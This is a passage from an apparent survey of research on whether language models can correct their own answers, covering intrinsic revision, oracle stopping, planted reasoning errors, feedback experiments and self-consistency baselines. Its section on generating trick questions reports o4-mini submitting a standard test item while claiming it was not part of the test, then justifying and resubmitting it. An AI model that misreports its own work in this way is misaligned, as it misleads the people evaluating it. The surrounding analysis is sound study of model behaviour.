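
The prompt's wording explains most of the harm. The remaining effect is an average gain of about one point. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, which is one question out of 1,221. A few gains were much larger. A Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters went from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K, but its first answers were worse than those of the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family, which started at 85.2%. Something other than difficult arithmetic probably caused the errors in those first answers, and almost any second pass would have fixed them. Even the "find problems" prompt raised this model's score to 86.2%.

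Liu and colleagues liken intrinsic correction to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. One of their tests supports the comparison, because reviewing an answer helped as much as reasoning before giving it. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA when it answered without reasoning first. A review that gave reasons before its verdict raised this to 75.92%, the same score the model got when it reasoned step by step from the start and never revised.

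Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and found no work showing that prompted models can correct themselves from their own feedback in general tasks. They found that correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training for the purpose, and in some tasks whose structure makes errors unusually easy to find and fix.

### Why accuracy can fall while errors get fixed

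The earlier formula for a single revision can also show what happens over many rounds. Let *a* again be the share of answers that are right beforehand. If a right answer stays right with probability *c*, and a wrong one becomes right with probability *s*, the new accuracy is

*a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*s*.

Rearranged, this is *s* + (*c* − *s*)·*a*. Accuracy stops changing when the old and new values are equal, which happens at

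*a*\* = *s* / (1 − *c* + *s*).

Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by *c* − *s*, so accuracy after *t* rounds is *a*\* + (*c* − *s*)^*t* · (*a*₀ − *a*\*), where *a*₀ is the starting accuracy.

A model that is right 80% of the time loses accuracy by revising if it keeps 95% of its right answers and repairs 15% of its wrong ones. Right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so it spoils 4 answers in every 100 and repairs 3. Accuracy falls to 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.79. A second round lowers it to 0.782, and further rounds bring it closer to 0.15 / (0.05 + 0.15) = 0.75. A model with the same revision rates that started at 60% would rise to 63% after one round and keep rising toward 75%. A model that starts at 80% and spoils 5% of its right answers has to repair more than 20% of its wrong ones to gain accuracy.

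Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models and eight benchmarks. They estimated *c* and *s* from one round of revision and predicted the next rounds. The predicted curves matched what the models did over five rounds. The match depends on *c* and *s* staying roughly constant, but *s* may well shrink because the wrong answers that survive several rounds are likely to be the hard ones.

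Oracle stopping amounts to setting *c* to 1. The limit is then 100% for any model that repairs even a small share of its wrong answers. With *s* at 0.15, ten rounds would lift the model in the example from 80% to 96%. Accuracy under oracle stopping must therefore rise, even for a program that changes its answers at random.

The formula also helps explain why GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% and then rose to 41.8%. If *c* and *s* were the same in both rounds, these scores imply that only 36% of right answers stayed right, while 46% of wrong ones became right. A model with those rates is hardly judging its answers. It changes them because the prompt told it to look for problems, and the small recovery comes from changing some of them back.

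### Tasks where checking is easy

Newer models do better, mainly on tasks where they can check an answer directly. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models at zero temperature in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* Their clearest case is SAT, in which the model has to make every clause of a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. A solution can be very hard to find, but the model can check one by substituting the values into the formula. The other benchmarks included BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge.

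They counted how many answers each model repaired and spoiled, which is enough to calculate *c*, *s* and the limit for each case. The limit is an extrapolation, since the models revised only once.

| Model and benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) | *c* | *s* | Limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 65.0 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 89 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6 | 92.7 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 99 |
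| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 93.6 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 34.5 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 85.1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2 | 35.4 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 37 |

The contrast is clearest in Claude Haiku 4.5. On SAT, it corrected about three-quarters of its wrong answers and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. On BBEH's multiple-choice questions, it changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Part of this difference may come from the prompts, since on BBEH the model had to write a separate critique before revising. Stav and colleagues suggest that models spoil so few right answers on SAT because those answers are easy to check. In Codenames, a word game where no clue is simply correct, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns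 and its score fell.

Within BBEH, revision helped more on the subtasks that two other language models had rated as easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Revision did little or nothing for subtasks such as recommending a movie. This pattern fits the SAT result, although the ratings come from only two models.

Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with independent answers or a longer first attempt, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. But their model corrected 74% of its errors and changed no correct answers to wrong ones. The GPT-3.5 experiments never found this, so the blanket claim that models cannot correct themselves no longer holds.

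### People and models under the same protocol

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same tasks in two passes. In the second pass, each person or model saw the task again with an earlier answer and a short explanation, and could keep or change the answer. The people were crowdworkers, about five per question, and the models were Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

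One task was to read a movie review and guess the reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. Another was to pick the line of reasoning that led to a chosen answer to a math question, whether or not that answer was right. The last was to answer questions about the order of events.

| Task and measure | People, first pass | People, second pass | Relative change, people | Relative change, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
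| Movie ratings, squared error | 2.43 | 2.00 | 17.8% better | 5.1% to 29.2% worse |
| Math reasoning, accuracy | 83.0% | 88.0% | 6.0% better | 1.8% worse to 0.6% better |
| Order of events, accuracy | 38.2% | 40.0% | 4.7% better | 3.0% worse to 2.2% better |

People improved on all three tasks. The models' scores barely changed on the two tasks with objective answers, and all five models got worse at guessing ratings. Two newer models did not improve on the math task, where GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

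The instructions caused part of the loss on movie ratings. The second prompt presented the earlier answer as another annotator's work and asked the model to agree or disagree. The model had no way to identify the answer as its own, and the invitation to disagree encouraged changes. When Tao and colleagues used a neutral prompt that allowed a change only if the model could identify a specific error, the models revised far less and the loss shrank but did not disappear. People also had more room to improve on this task, because their first guesses were worse than those of every model. After revising, they were still behind Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1.

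To see whether the earlier answer made a difference, Tao and colleagues compared revision with asking the question again, ten times per model. On the two objective tasks, eight of the ten comparisons showed no significant difference. Claude 3.5 got significantly worse at the math task, from 82.9% to 80.9%, and significantly better at ordering events, from 53.0% to 54.8%. Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly, but their results table includes this gain. The gain is small, and one such result among ten could be luck, though its *p*-value of 0.002 makes that less likely.

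On the math task, the models changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to recognize their errors. The accuracy recursion shows why this may not be enough to improve accuracy. If 80% of first answers are right, a model that revises wrong answers three times as often as right ones still revises more right answers than wrong ones. It also has to find the correct replacement. When the experimenters told the models which answers were wrong, Mistral Large and Llama fixed only 17% of them, while random guessing among the other three options would have fixed 33%. DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 41%.

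### Does rereading add information?

Tao and colleagues argue from these results that, in general, a model without outside information cannot reduce its uncertainty about the correct answer by conditioning on its own answer. If this were a theorem about what models can achieve, no prompt could make intrinsic correction work.

The first half of the argument is sound in the technical sense of information theory. A model produces its first answer from the question, its weights and some random choices, so the answer can't contain information about the solution beyond what was in the question and the weights. But the question in a mathematical problem already determines the solution, so the model has all the information it needs at the start and lacks only computation.

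Further computation can find an error that earlier computation missed, even with no outside information. Suppose a model has to say whether 8,633 is prime, and answers yes after trying a few small divisors. On a second pass it tries more of them and finds that 89 × 97 = 8,633, which proves the number is not prime. SAT is the same kind of problem, and Claude Haiku 4.5's repairs there are a direct counterexample to the strong form of the claim that models can't correct themselves without outside information.

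The human results also count against the strong form of the argument, which would rule out improvement for people as well as models under these conditions. The crowdworkers improved on all three tasks, even though they too received no outside information between passes.

The "information gain" that Tao and colleagues report does not support the claim. It is close to zero on the math task and negative on ratings. They acknowledge that it restates accuracy and squared error on a different scale, so it adds no evidence beyond the scores. Their experiments show only that when these models reread a short answer with a one- or two-sentence explanation, they mostly produced a new answer much like the ones they would have given anyway.

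Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct one at first. It may not have done enough work the first time, or it may be better at checking answers than at finding them. Revision can help in either case, but only if the model uses the second pass to do new work.

### Revising an open-ended task

*Illusions of reflection* tested revision on a task that, like most real work, has no short answer to check. Eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, had to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions whose obvious answers are wrong. In a well-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Each new item had to contain a similar trap, have one correct answer, and not copy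 a published item.

Three language models judged the items, and an item failed if any judge rejected it on any criterion. The model being tested then wrote an explanation of the failure, keywords, or instructions for itself, and tried again. It revised only rejected items, so the correction was not purely intrinsic and the score could not fall.

The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%, but a second try would produce much of that gain by luck. If every item had a 23% chance of passing and each failure got one more independent try, the share would reach 41%. In the version of the task where the models had to invent items, the share rose from 17% to 28%, slightly below the 31% expected from luck. In the version where they could look for existing trick questions outside the test, it rose from 29% to 60%, against an expected 49%. This calculation is rough because it treats all items as equally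 difficult, but it suggests that reflection helped only when the models could look for existing questions.

Simply retrying did about as well as writing keywords or instructions, while writing explanations did better by roughly one item. Failed revisions repeated the original type of failure 85% of the time, compared with the 75% expected from random draws from the usual mix of failures. In one session, o4-mini picked a riddle about lily pads that double in number every day and wrote that it was not part of the test, though it is one of the test's standard items. On its second attempt, the model justified this choice and submitted the same riddle again.

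The judges agreed only moderately with human raters, so the exact pass rates are uncertain, but that would not explain why the model reused the lily pads. The model could state the rule against copying, but it did not check its choice against the items it was supposed to avoid.

### Checking inside one chain of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought and often interrupt it with phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me check". This is also reflection without outside information, but it happens before the model gives an answer, and developers have trained these models with rewards for correct answers.

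One way to test whether a model can correct itself is to plant an error in its reasoning and see whether it recovers. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A different model then changed one detail, such as 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division. The first model continued from the altered text as if the text were its own, with no hint that anything was wrong.

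| Model | GSM8K, no planted error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no planted error | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

The small models usually carried the planted error through to the end. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest reasoning model in the test, recovered almost completely. Llama 3.3, which is not a reasoning model, recovered often. In one solution, the planted text set overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate. Llama used that figure, then wrote that the problem specified 1.2 and recalculated.

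Such errors are easier to catch than most, because they contradict the problem a few lines above. A model's own mistakes are steps that it gave high probability when writing them, so it may accept them again when rereading them. Recovery also depends on whether the text is in a familiar style. QwQ's GSM8K score after a planted error dropped from 66.4% to 24.0% when it had to continue a passage begun by another model. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that changes in style, as well as errors in content, can impair recovery. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) confirmed that reasoning models often reach the right final answer despite a planted error.

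Smaller models without this training have trouble correcting errors even with help. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models, among them Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, solved fewer than 40% of problems after the experimenters pointed out where the error was. Expressions of uncertainty that the experimenters inserted did steer the models away from wrong paths. The paper concludes that the main obstacle is noticing the error during reasoning, though the low success rate suggests that fixing it is difficult too.

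Tests with planted errors show that a model can recover from mistakes, but they provide little evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of math problems. They marked every point where a model reached a possible final answer and counted everything after the first such point as reflection. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and typically fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

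These figures cover only what happens after a first answer, so they exclude cases where a model writes "Wait" halfway through its reasoning and corrects a mistake before answering. Reflection after the first answer still helped slightly. Unlike GPT-3.5 when it was told to find problems, these models seldom abandoned a right answer.

A more direct test is to suppress the reflective steps and measure the effect on accuracy. Models reflect more when they struggle, so heavy reflection is associated with wrong answers, and merely comparing solutions with more and less reflection would be misleading. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by changing the model's internal activity. They computed the average difference between its internal state at the start of reflective steps and at the start of other steps. On new problems, they subtracted a multiple of this difference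 each time the model began a step, which made reflective steps rarer.

At the strongest setting, three reasoning models used between 21% and 48% fewer tokens on GSM8K and MATH-500, and lost between 0.1 and 3.8 points of accuracy. QwQ-32B lost hardly any accuracy, going from 93.1% to 92.7% on MATH-500 with a fifth fewer tokens. A small model based on Llama 8B lost the most, falling from 86.0% to 82.1% on MATH-500. Removing all reflection could reduce accuracy further, because the steps that remained may have included the most useful ones. Yan and colleagues also tried adding reflective steps, which improved accuracy little for the number of extra tokens used. The Llama-based model gained 0.9 points on MATH-500 with 50% more tokens, and 0.2 points on GSM8K with more than twice as many.

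## How much of the gain comes from being told that an attempt failed?

Agents usually reflect only after something outside the model, such as an answer key or a test, has shown that an attempt failed. That feedback can raise the score even if the agent learns nothing from it.

Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly. A program keeps the right answers and has the model retry the rest. Each retry is a random pick among the three options the model has not yet chosen, so a third of the wrong answers become right and accuracy rises to 80%. A second round of random picks would raise it to 90%, and a third to 100%. If a share *a* of the first answers is right and each question has *n* options, the first round of retries adds (1 − *a*)/(*n* − 1) to accuracy.

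The verdict helps here by ruling out a wrong option. It also prevents the model from changing a right answer, which is the oracle stopping that Huang and colleagues criticized. If the answer can be any number or any program, ruling out one wrong answer barely helps. Knowing when to stop is still useful, because a model that produces varied answers will sometimes produce a right one.

### Adding information step by step

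Renze and Guven measured how much of the gain comes from telling a model that its answer was wrong. They gave nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, an exam of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten sources, covering subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. After each wrong answer, they showed the model its solution and the correct answer. The model then wrote an explanation of its error, keywords, a worked solution, instructions for that question and general advice for similar ones. They used find-and-replace to remove the answer options from this text.

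Eight agents then retried the failed questions, each with different parts of the text. The table shows the percentage of all questions answered correctly, averaged across the nine models.

| What the agent received | Average of nine models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, no retry | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| News of failure only | 69.6 | 82.7 |
| Keywords | 71.3 | 83.2 |
| General advice | 71.6 | 84.0 |
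| Instructions | 72.1 | 84.9 |
| Explanation | 76.1 | 87.6 |
| Worked solution | 78.0 | 92.5 |
| All of these texts | 79.6 | 93.2 |
| All of these texts, answer not removed | 87.7 | 97.1 |

The plain retry gained 7.6 points on average, and general advice added only two more. More than half of those two points came from one model, Llama 2 70B. Across the other eight models, advice beat the plain retry by less than a point.

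Explanations and worked solutions helped much more, but they could leak the answer. In the sample reflection that the models received as a guide, the task is to multiply the number of letters in the name of Iowa State University's city by the number in the name of its state. The worked solution states that "Ames" and "Iowa" have four letters each and that 4 × 4 is 16. Deleting "16" does not hide the answer, because the reader can still multiply 4 × 4. Renze and Guven acknowledge that the explanations, instructions and solutions give indirect guidance of this kind. An agent that knew only that it had failed could not have written them, so their scores are poor evidence about ordinary reflection. The general advice also came from a model that had seen the answer.

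All eight agents scored higher than the first answers did (*p* < 0.001), but oracle stopping almost guaranteed that result. Since no agent could lose points, correcting 13 of 1,000 answers by chance would be enough to reach *p* < 0.001.

GPT-4 got 214 questions wrong. Guessing at random among the other options would have corrected about 60 of them, far more than 13, even allowing for the five-option questions in the law exams and one of the math sets. GPT-4 corrected 41 when told only that its answer was wrong, and 54 with general advice.

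GPT-4 likely did worse than chance partly because the retry prompt did not include its previous answer. It was told that it had been wrong but not which option to avoid, and the temperature was zero, so it may often have chosen the same one again. Renze and Guven suggest that successful retries came from the model either being more careful or choosing its second most likely answer. The new wording alone may also have changed some answers.

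### Guessing with a reliable checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on problems with too many possible answers for elimination to help much. In Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph coloring, it had to color the points of a small network so that no two connected points had the same color. In Blocksworld, it had to plan the moves to stack blocks in a given arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld has the same planning problems with the usual names replaced by unrelated words, such as "succumb" for an action.

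GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds per problem. In one version of the experiment it checked its own answers, and in the others a conventional program checked them without error. Stechly and colleagues varied how much of the program's findings GPT-4 received. In the version with the least feedback, it received only the original prompt again, with no findings and no record of earlier attempts. The program ended the rounds as soon as an answer passed. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems solved.

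| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Checker, news of failure only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Checker, first error named | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Checker, all errors named | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Same prompt up to 15 times, checker decides when to stop | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
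| Same prompt up to 25 times, checker decides when to stop | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers, no checker | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-checking failed badly on graph coloring because GPT-4 was poor at judging colorings. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings, so in the main experiment it would have discarded correct answers and kept trying. It rejected only 15% of correct Blocksworld plans, and Blocksworld was the one problem set where self-checking helped.

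The last rows of the table separate the effect of the checker from that of the extra attempts. Choosing the most common of 15 answers was hardly better than taking a single answer. When the checker chose instead, GPT-4 solved far more problems with 15 attempts, even though it was never told that an attempt had failed. Much of the benefit of an outcome signal can therefore come from the program that decides when to stop, without the model using the signal.

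Stechly and colleagues conclude that the amount of feedback made very little difference, which is a fair summary for three of the problem sets but not for Blocksworld. There, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, which was 19 points better than sending the same prompt 15 times. This may be because errors in Blocksworld are easy to understand and repair once someone points them out. In Mystery Blocksworld, the same kind of feedback came in unfamiliar words and didn't help.

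It is still unclear whether detailed feedback helps newer models plan. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on a puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking reached its best score, 68%, with feedback that suggested what to do, but with one style of prompt its score fell steadily as the feedback became more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini had already reached their best scores when the program only saved their progress and prompted them again.

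### Finding an error and fixing it

Telling a model where its error is gives it more information than telling it only that it failed, but much less than explaining the error. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested how well models find errors and how well they fix them when told the location. They used 2,186 chains of reasoning by PaLM 2, a Google model, on tasks such as sorting words, tracking swapped objects and doing arithmetic. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each chain, except on one task, where a program did.

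Models were bad at finding the mistaken step. GPT-4 did best of the five tested. When it judged chains one step at a time, it identified the mistaken step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 53% of them. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed with one another almost perfectly.

To test whether a model can fix an error it doesn't have to find, Tyen and colleagues cut each chain of reasoning just before the first wrong step. Without being told what was wrong, PaLM 2 rewrote the step, with up to eight tries to produce something different, and then finished the solution. Averaged over the five tasks, this corrected 28% of the wrong answers, compared with 14% when the cut came at a random place. Redoing the solution from a random place therefore accounts for about half of the gain, and knowing where the error was accounts for the rest.

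The method also changed some right answers to wrong ones when the reasoning behind them was faulty. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the object-tracking task, a model starting at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

The best models have since become much better at finding errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* includes results for the same chains. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 averaged 84% across the five tasks, while GPT-4 averaged 40% when it judged whole chains at once. The claim in the original paper's title that models cannot find reasoning errors is therefore out of date for these tasks. But an older model wrote the chains, and o3 might be worse at spotting errors in its own work.

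### When the feedback is nearly perfect

If models only needed information about their errors, excellent feedback should let them correct nearly all the errors. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended thinking). The models had up to ten rounds of feedback on nine sets of problems, including AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions).

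The weakest feedback was one sentence saying that the answer was wrong. The strongest came from another model, GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the correct answer and, for some problem sets, a full solution. It explained which step was wrong and how to fix it, and a filter masked the final answer if it appeared.

Detailed feedback clearly helped. With the strongest feedback, Llama 4 Maverick ended at 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points (eight of 30 problems) higher than when it was told only whether its answer was right. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, 10.6 points higher. The verdict alone left it at about 86% on GPQA, although the questions have four options and a program that never repeated an answer would have reached 100% by the fourth attempt. On other multiple-choice questions, Jiang and colleagues saw models repeatedly return to one or two options that had already been marked wrong.

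Even with the strongest feedback, every model leveled off below its target, the accuracy it would have reached by using all of the sound feedback. The best models ended 15 to 25 points short on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds on four of the problem sets. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them to failing to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with its labels in 96% of the cases they checked.

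A model may fail to use feedback because it ignores the correction, or because it understands the correction but can't carry it out. Inability seems the more likely explanation for an artificial task that applied the rules of base-16 multiplication to ordinary numbers, on which no model scored above 20%. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between the failure to use feedback and the model's confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

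The models had failed to eliminate repeated answers from the verdict alone, so a program did it for them. The model generated 25 answers, and the program discarded any the model had already tried, then picked one of the rest at random. Scores improved but stayed below the target.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that stated the problem but did not fix it. The tests for one programming task called a function named "any_account_below_zero", but the instructions never mentioned that name. After each failure, the feedback showed the call. Qwen3 Coder Flash submitted the same program three times. On its fourth attempt, it wrote that the names did not match and blamed a copying error in the instructions, but it kept the old name. Its fifth attempt was identical to its first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same feedback, renamed its function on the second attempt and passed.

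Having the failed attempt in the prompt may be part of the problem, since language models tend to continue patterns they have just read. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured this in six small models using software tools. All six were more likely to repeat a failed call word for word when the prompt included the call and its error message. Nearly all of the effect came from the call rather than the error message.

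### Dividing the gain between signal and text

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) gave thirteen open models up to ten attempts at each problem, stopping when they got the answer right. The models retried with no feedback text, with feedback they had written themselves, or with feedback from another model acting as a teacher, which did not see the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts.

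| Benchmark | No feedback | Own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| Linguini (linguistic puzzles) | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

A model's own feedback added less than five points on three of the four benchmarks. It added more on ARC-AGI-1, but there the model writing the feedback also saw details such as where the answer differed from the correct grid. The scores in the teacher column are somewhat inflated, because Cupiał and colleagues selected the best teacher for each model after seeing the results.

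Yen and colleagues found a similar pattern on questions that require specialist knowledge, where an answer must meet a long list of requirements. They measured the share of initially missed requirements that a model met in its best later attempt. The share was 36.5% with independent retries and 34.4% when the model was told only that its attempt had failed. With written criticism, it was 36.8% if the critic had not seen the requirements and 73.8% if it had.

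Some of these requirements are nearly impossible to guess. In one task, the model plays a strength coach for women, and a user on a men's netball team asks for a training plan. The model has to refuse and give the user's gender as the reason. An agent told only that its polite refusal had failed would have little chance of working this out. Even with feedback on this point, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept citing the netball team instead.

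The next table compares the gains from retrying with and without various kinds of added information. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy, except those from Tyen and colleagues and Yen and colleagues, which are percentages of errors fixed.

| Added information | Gain without it | Gain with it |
|---|---|---|
| General advice (Renze and Guven) | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Model's own feedback, Omni-MATH (Cupiał and colleagues) | 20.7 | 24.7 |
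| Criticism without sight of the requirements (Yen and colleagues) | 36.5 | 36.8 |
| First error, graph coloring (Stechly and colleagues) | 24 | 21 |
| First error, Blocksworld (Stechly and colleagues) | 28 | 47 |
| Location of the error (Tyen and colleagues) | 14 | 28 |
| Best teacher's feedback, Omni-MATH (Cupiał and colleagues) | 20.7 | 36.9 |
| Worked solution (Renze and Guven) | 7.6 | 16.0 |
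| Criticism informed by the requirements (Yen and colleagues) | 36.5 | 73.8 |

In these experiments, retrying with some kind of verdict produced roughly half or more of the full gain. Text made a large difference mainly when its writer knew something the model did not, such as where the error was or what the graders wanted, and otherwise added little. Jiang and colleagues also found large gains from informed text, but their models did not make full use of it.

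A strong model can sometimes infer why its attempt failed without being given an explanation. On two programming benchmarks in *Seq@K*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw its failed program and a sentence saying that hidden tests had rejected it. It solved 17 to 26 percentage points more problems within five attempts than it did with five independent attempts. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the same information changed the result by at most 3.3 points. Sonnet apparently worked out why its program had failed, which is the purpose of reflection, without being asked to write a separate note.

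### Tests that a model writes for itself

A coding agent often has no answer key, so it writes its own tests, each with an input and an expected output. Running the program on the input provides outside information about what the program does. But the expected output comes only from the model's own judgment, so if the model has misunderstood the task, the program and the test may contain the same mistake. Feedback from such tests is therefore partly external and partly intrinsic.

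Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, began by measuring how much reliable tests help a model repair its code. On a stricter version of MBPP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet initially scored 77.0%. After two rounds of repair, it scored 83.3% when told only that its program had failed, and 86.0% when also shown the details. Being told of the failure thus accounted for about 70% of the gain.

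When the models had to rely on tests they had written themselves, repair did poorly on the easy problems of HumanEval and MBPP but showed some promise on harder contest problems. Chen and colleagues blame the poor results on wrong verdicts from the tests. These do more damage on easy problems because more of the programs are already right. Suppose a model's tests reject 80% of wrong programs and 10% of right ones. If 90% of its programs are right, the tests reject nine right programs for every eight wrong ones, so more than half of the repairs are made to programs that didn't need them. If only 30% are right, the tests reject three right programs for every 56 wrong ones.

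Reflexion had many such false alarms on MBPP. On HumanEval, according to Chen and colleagues, it checked programs against the benchmark's hidden tests before repairing them. If so, its gain there may come partly from using those tests, as well as its self-written ones, to decide when to stop.

A model can also use information from running a program without relying on its own judgment of whether the program works. Chen and colleagues showed models the intermediate values of a program's variables as it ran, but not whether it had passed, and found promising improvements on both easy and hard problems.

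Coding agents seem to use many of their tests in a similar way. Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined 5,000 attempts by six models to fix real software issues. The models' test files contained far more statements that print values than statements that check a condition. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote test files, yet resolved nearly as many issues as the best model.

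## Does reflecting beat spending the same computation on more attempts?

Reflection uses extra tokens, which the model could instead use to make more independent attempts. For questions with short answers, the usual way to combine these attempts is self-consistency, which returns the most common answer.

### Matching a method to its own cost

Mirzaei compares each method with self-consistency at the same number of tokens. The model first writes 16 independent solutions to every question. To estimate self-consistency's accuracy with four solutions, the program draws four from this pool, takes the most common answer and adds up their tokens. It repeats the draw 200 times and averages the results. Doing this for eight sample sizes between 1 and 16 gives a curve of accuracy against tokens used.

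The computation used by the method under test usually falls between two points on the curve. On competition mathematics, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters (7B) used an average of 2,627 tokens per question with Self-Refine, in which it criticized and rewrote its answer three times. An independent solution took 536 tokens, so 2,627 tokens would be enough for 4.9 of them. The program draws a straight line between the results for four and six solutions, which gives an accuracy of 73.0% at 2,627 tokens. Self-Refine scored 66.7%, 6.3 points lower.

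This procedure slightly favors the method under test. The true curve flattens as it rises, so it lies a little above the straight line. The token count also includes only what the model writes, so it omits the drafts a model has to reread when it revises.

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) made the first such comparison of several strategies, giving each the same limit of 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens. Self-consistency usually won, and Reflexion did worst of the three strategies examined most closely. Reflexion clearly beat self-consistency only when an oracle told it which answers were correct. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, it accepted 99% of the correct ones on GSM8K but caught only 16% of the wrong ones. On HotpotQA it caught 3% of the wrong ones. The paper used only 100 questions per benchmark and gave no margins of error, so some of the smaller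 differences may be luck.

Majority voting favors the answer the model already tends to give, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one with probability 0.6. A majority of three independent attempts is right 65% of the time, and a majority of seven is right 71% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the same votes are right only 35% and 29% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they added samples on questions where the most common answer was wrong.

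### Small models on mathematics problems

Mirzaei compared seven methods, including planning before answering and a debate between copies of the model, on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but Mirzaei ran only four of the methods on the 7B model. No method had access to the correct answers.

No method was reliably better than sampling in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. In all ten, the model had to assess or rewrite its own output. Only two of the ten remain significant under a stricter correction for the total number of comparisons. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Self-Refine and for a version of Reflexion that Mirzaei forced to reflect and retry three times on every question. The sampling columns show self-consistency with the same amount of computation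 as the method to their left.

| Model and benchmark | Single answer | Self-Refine | Sampling | Forced Reflexion | Sampling |
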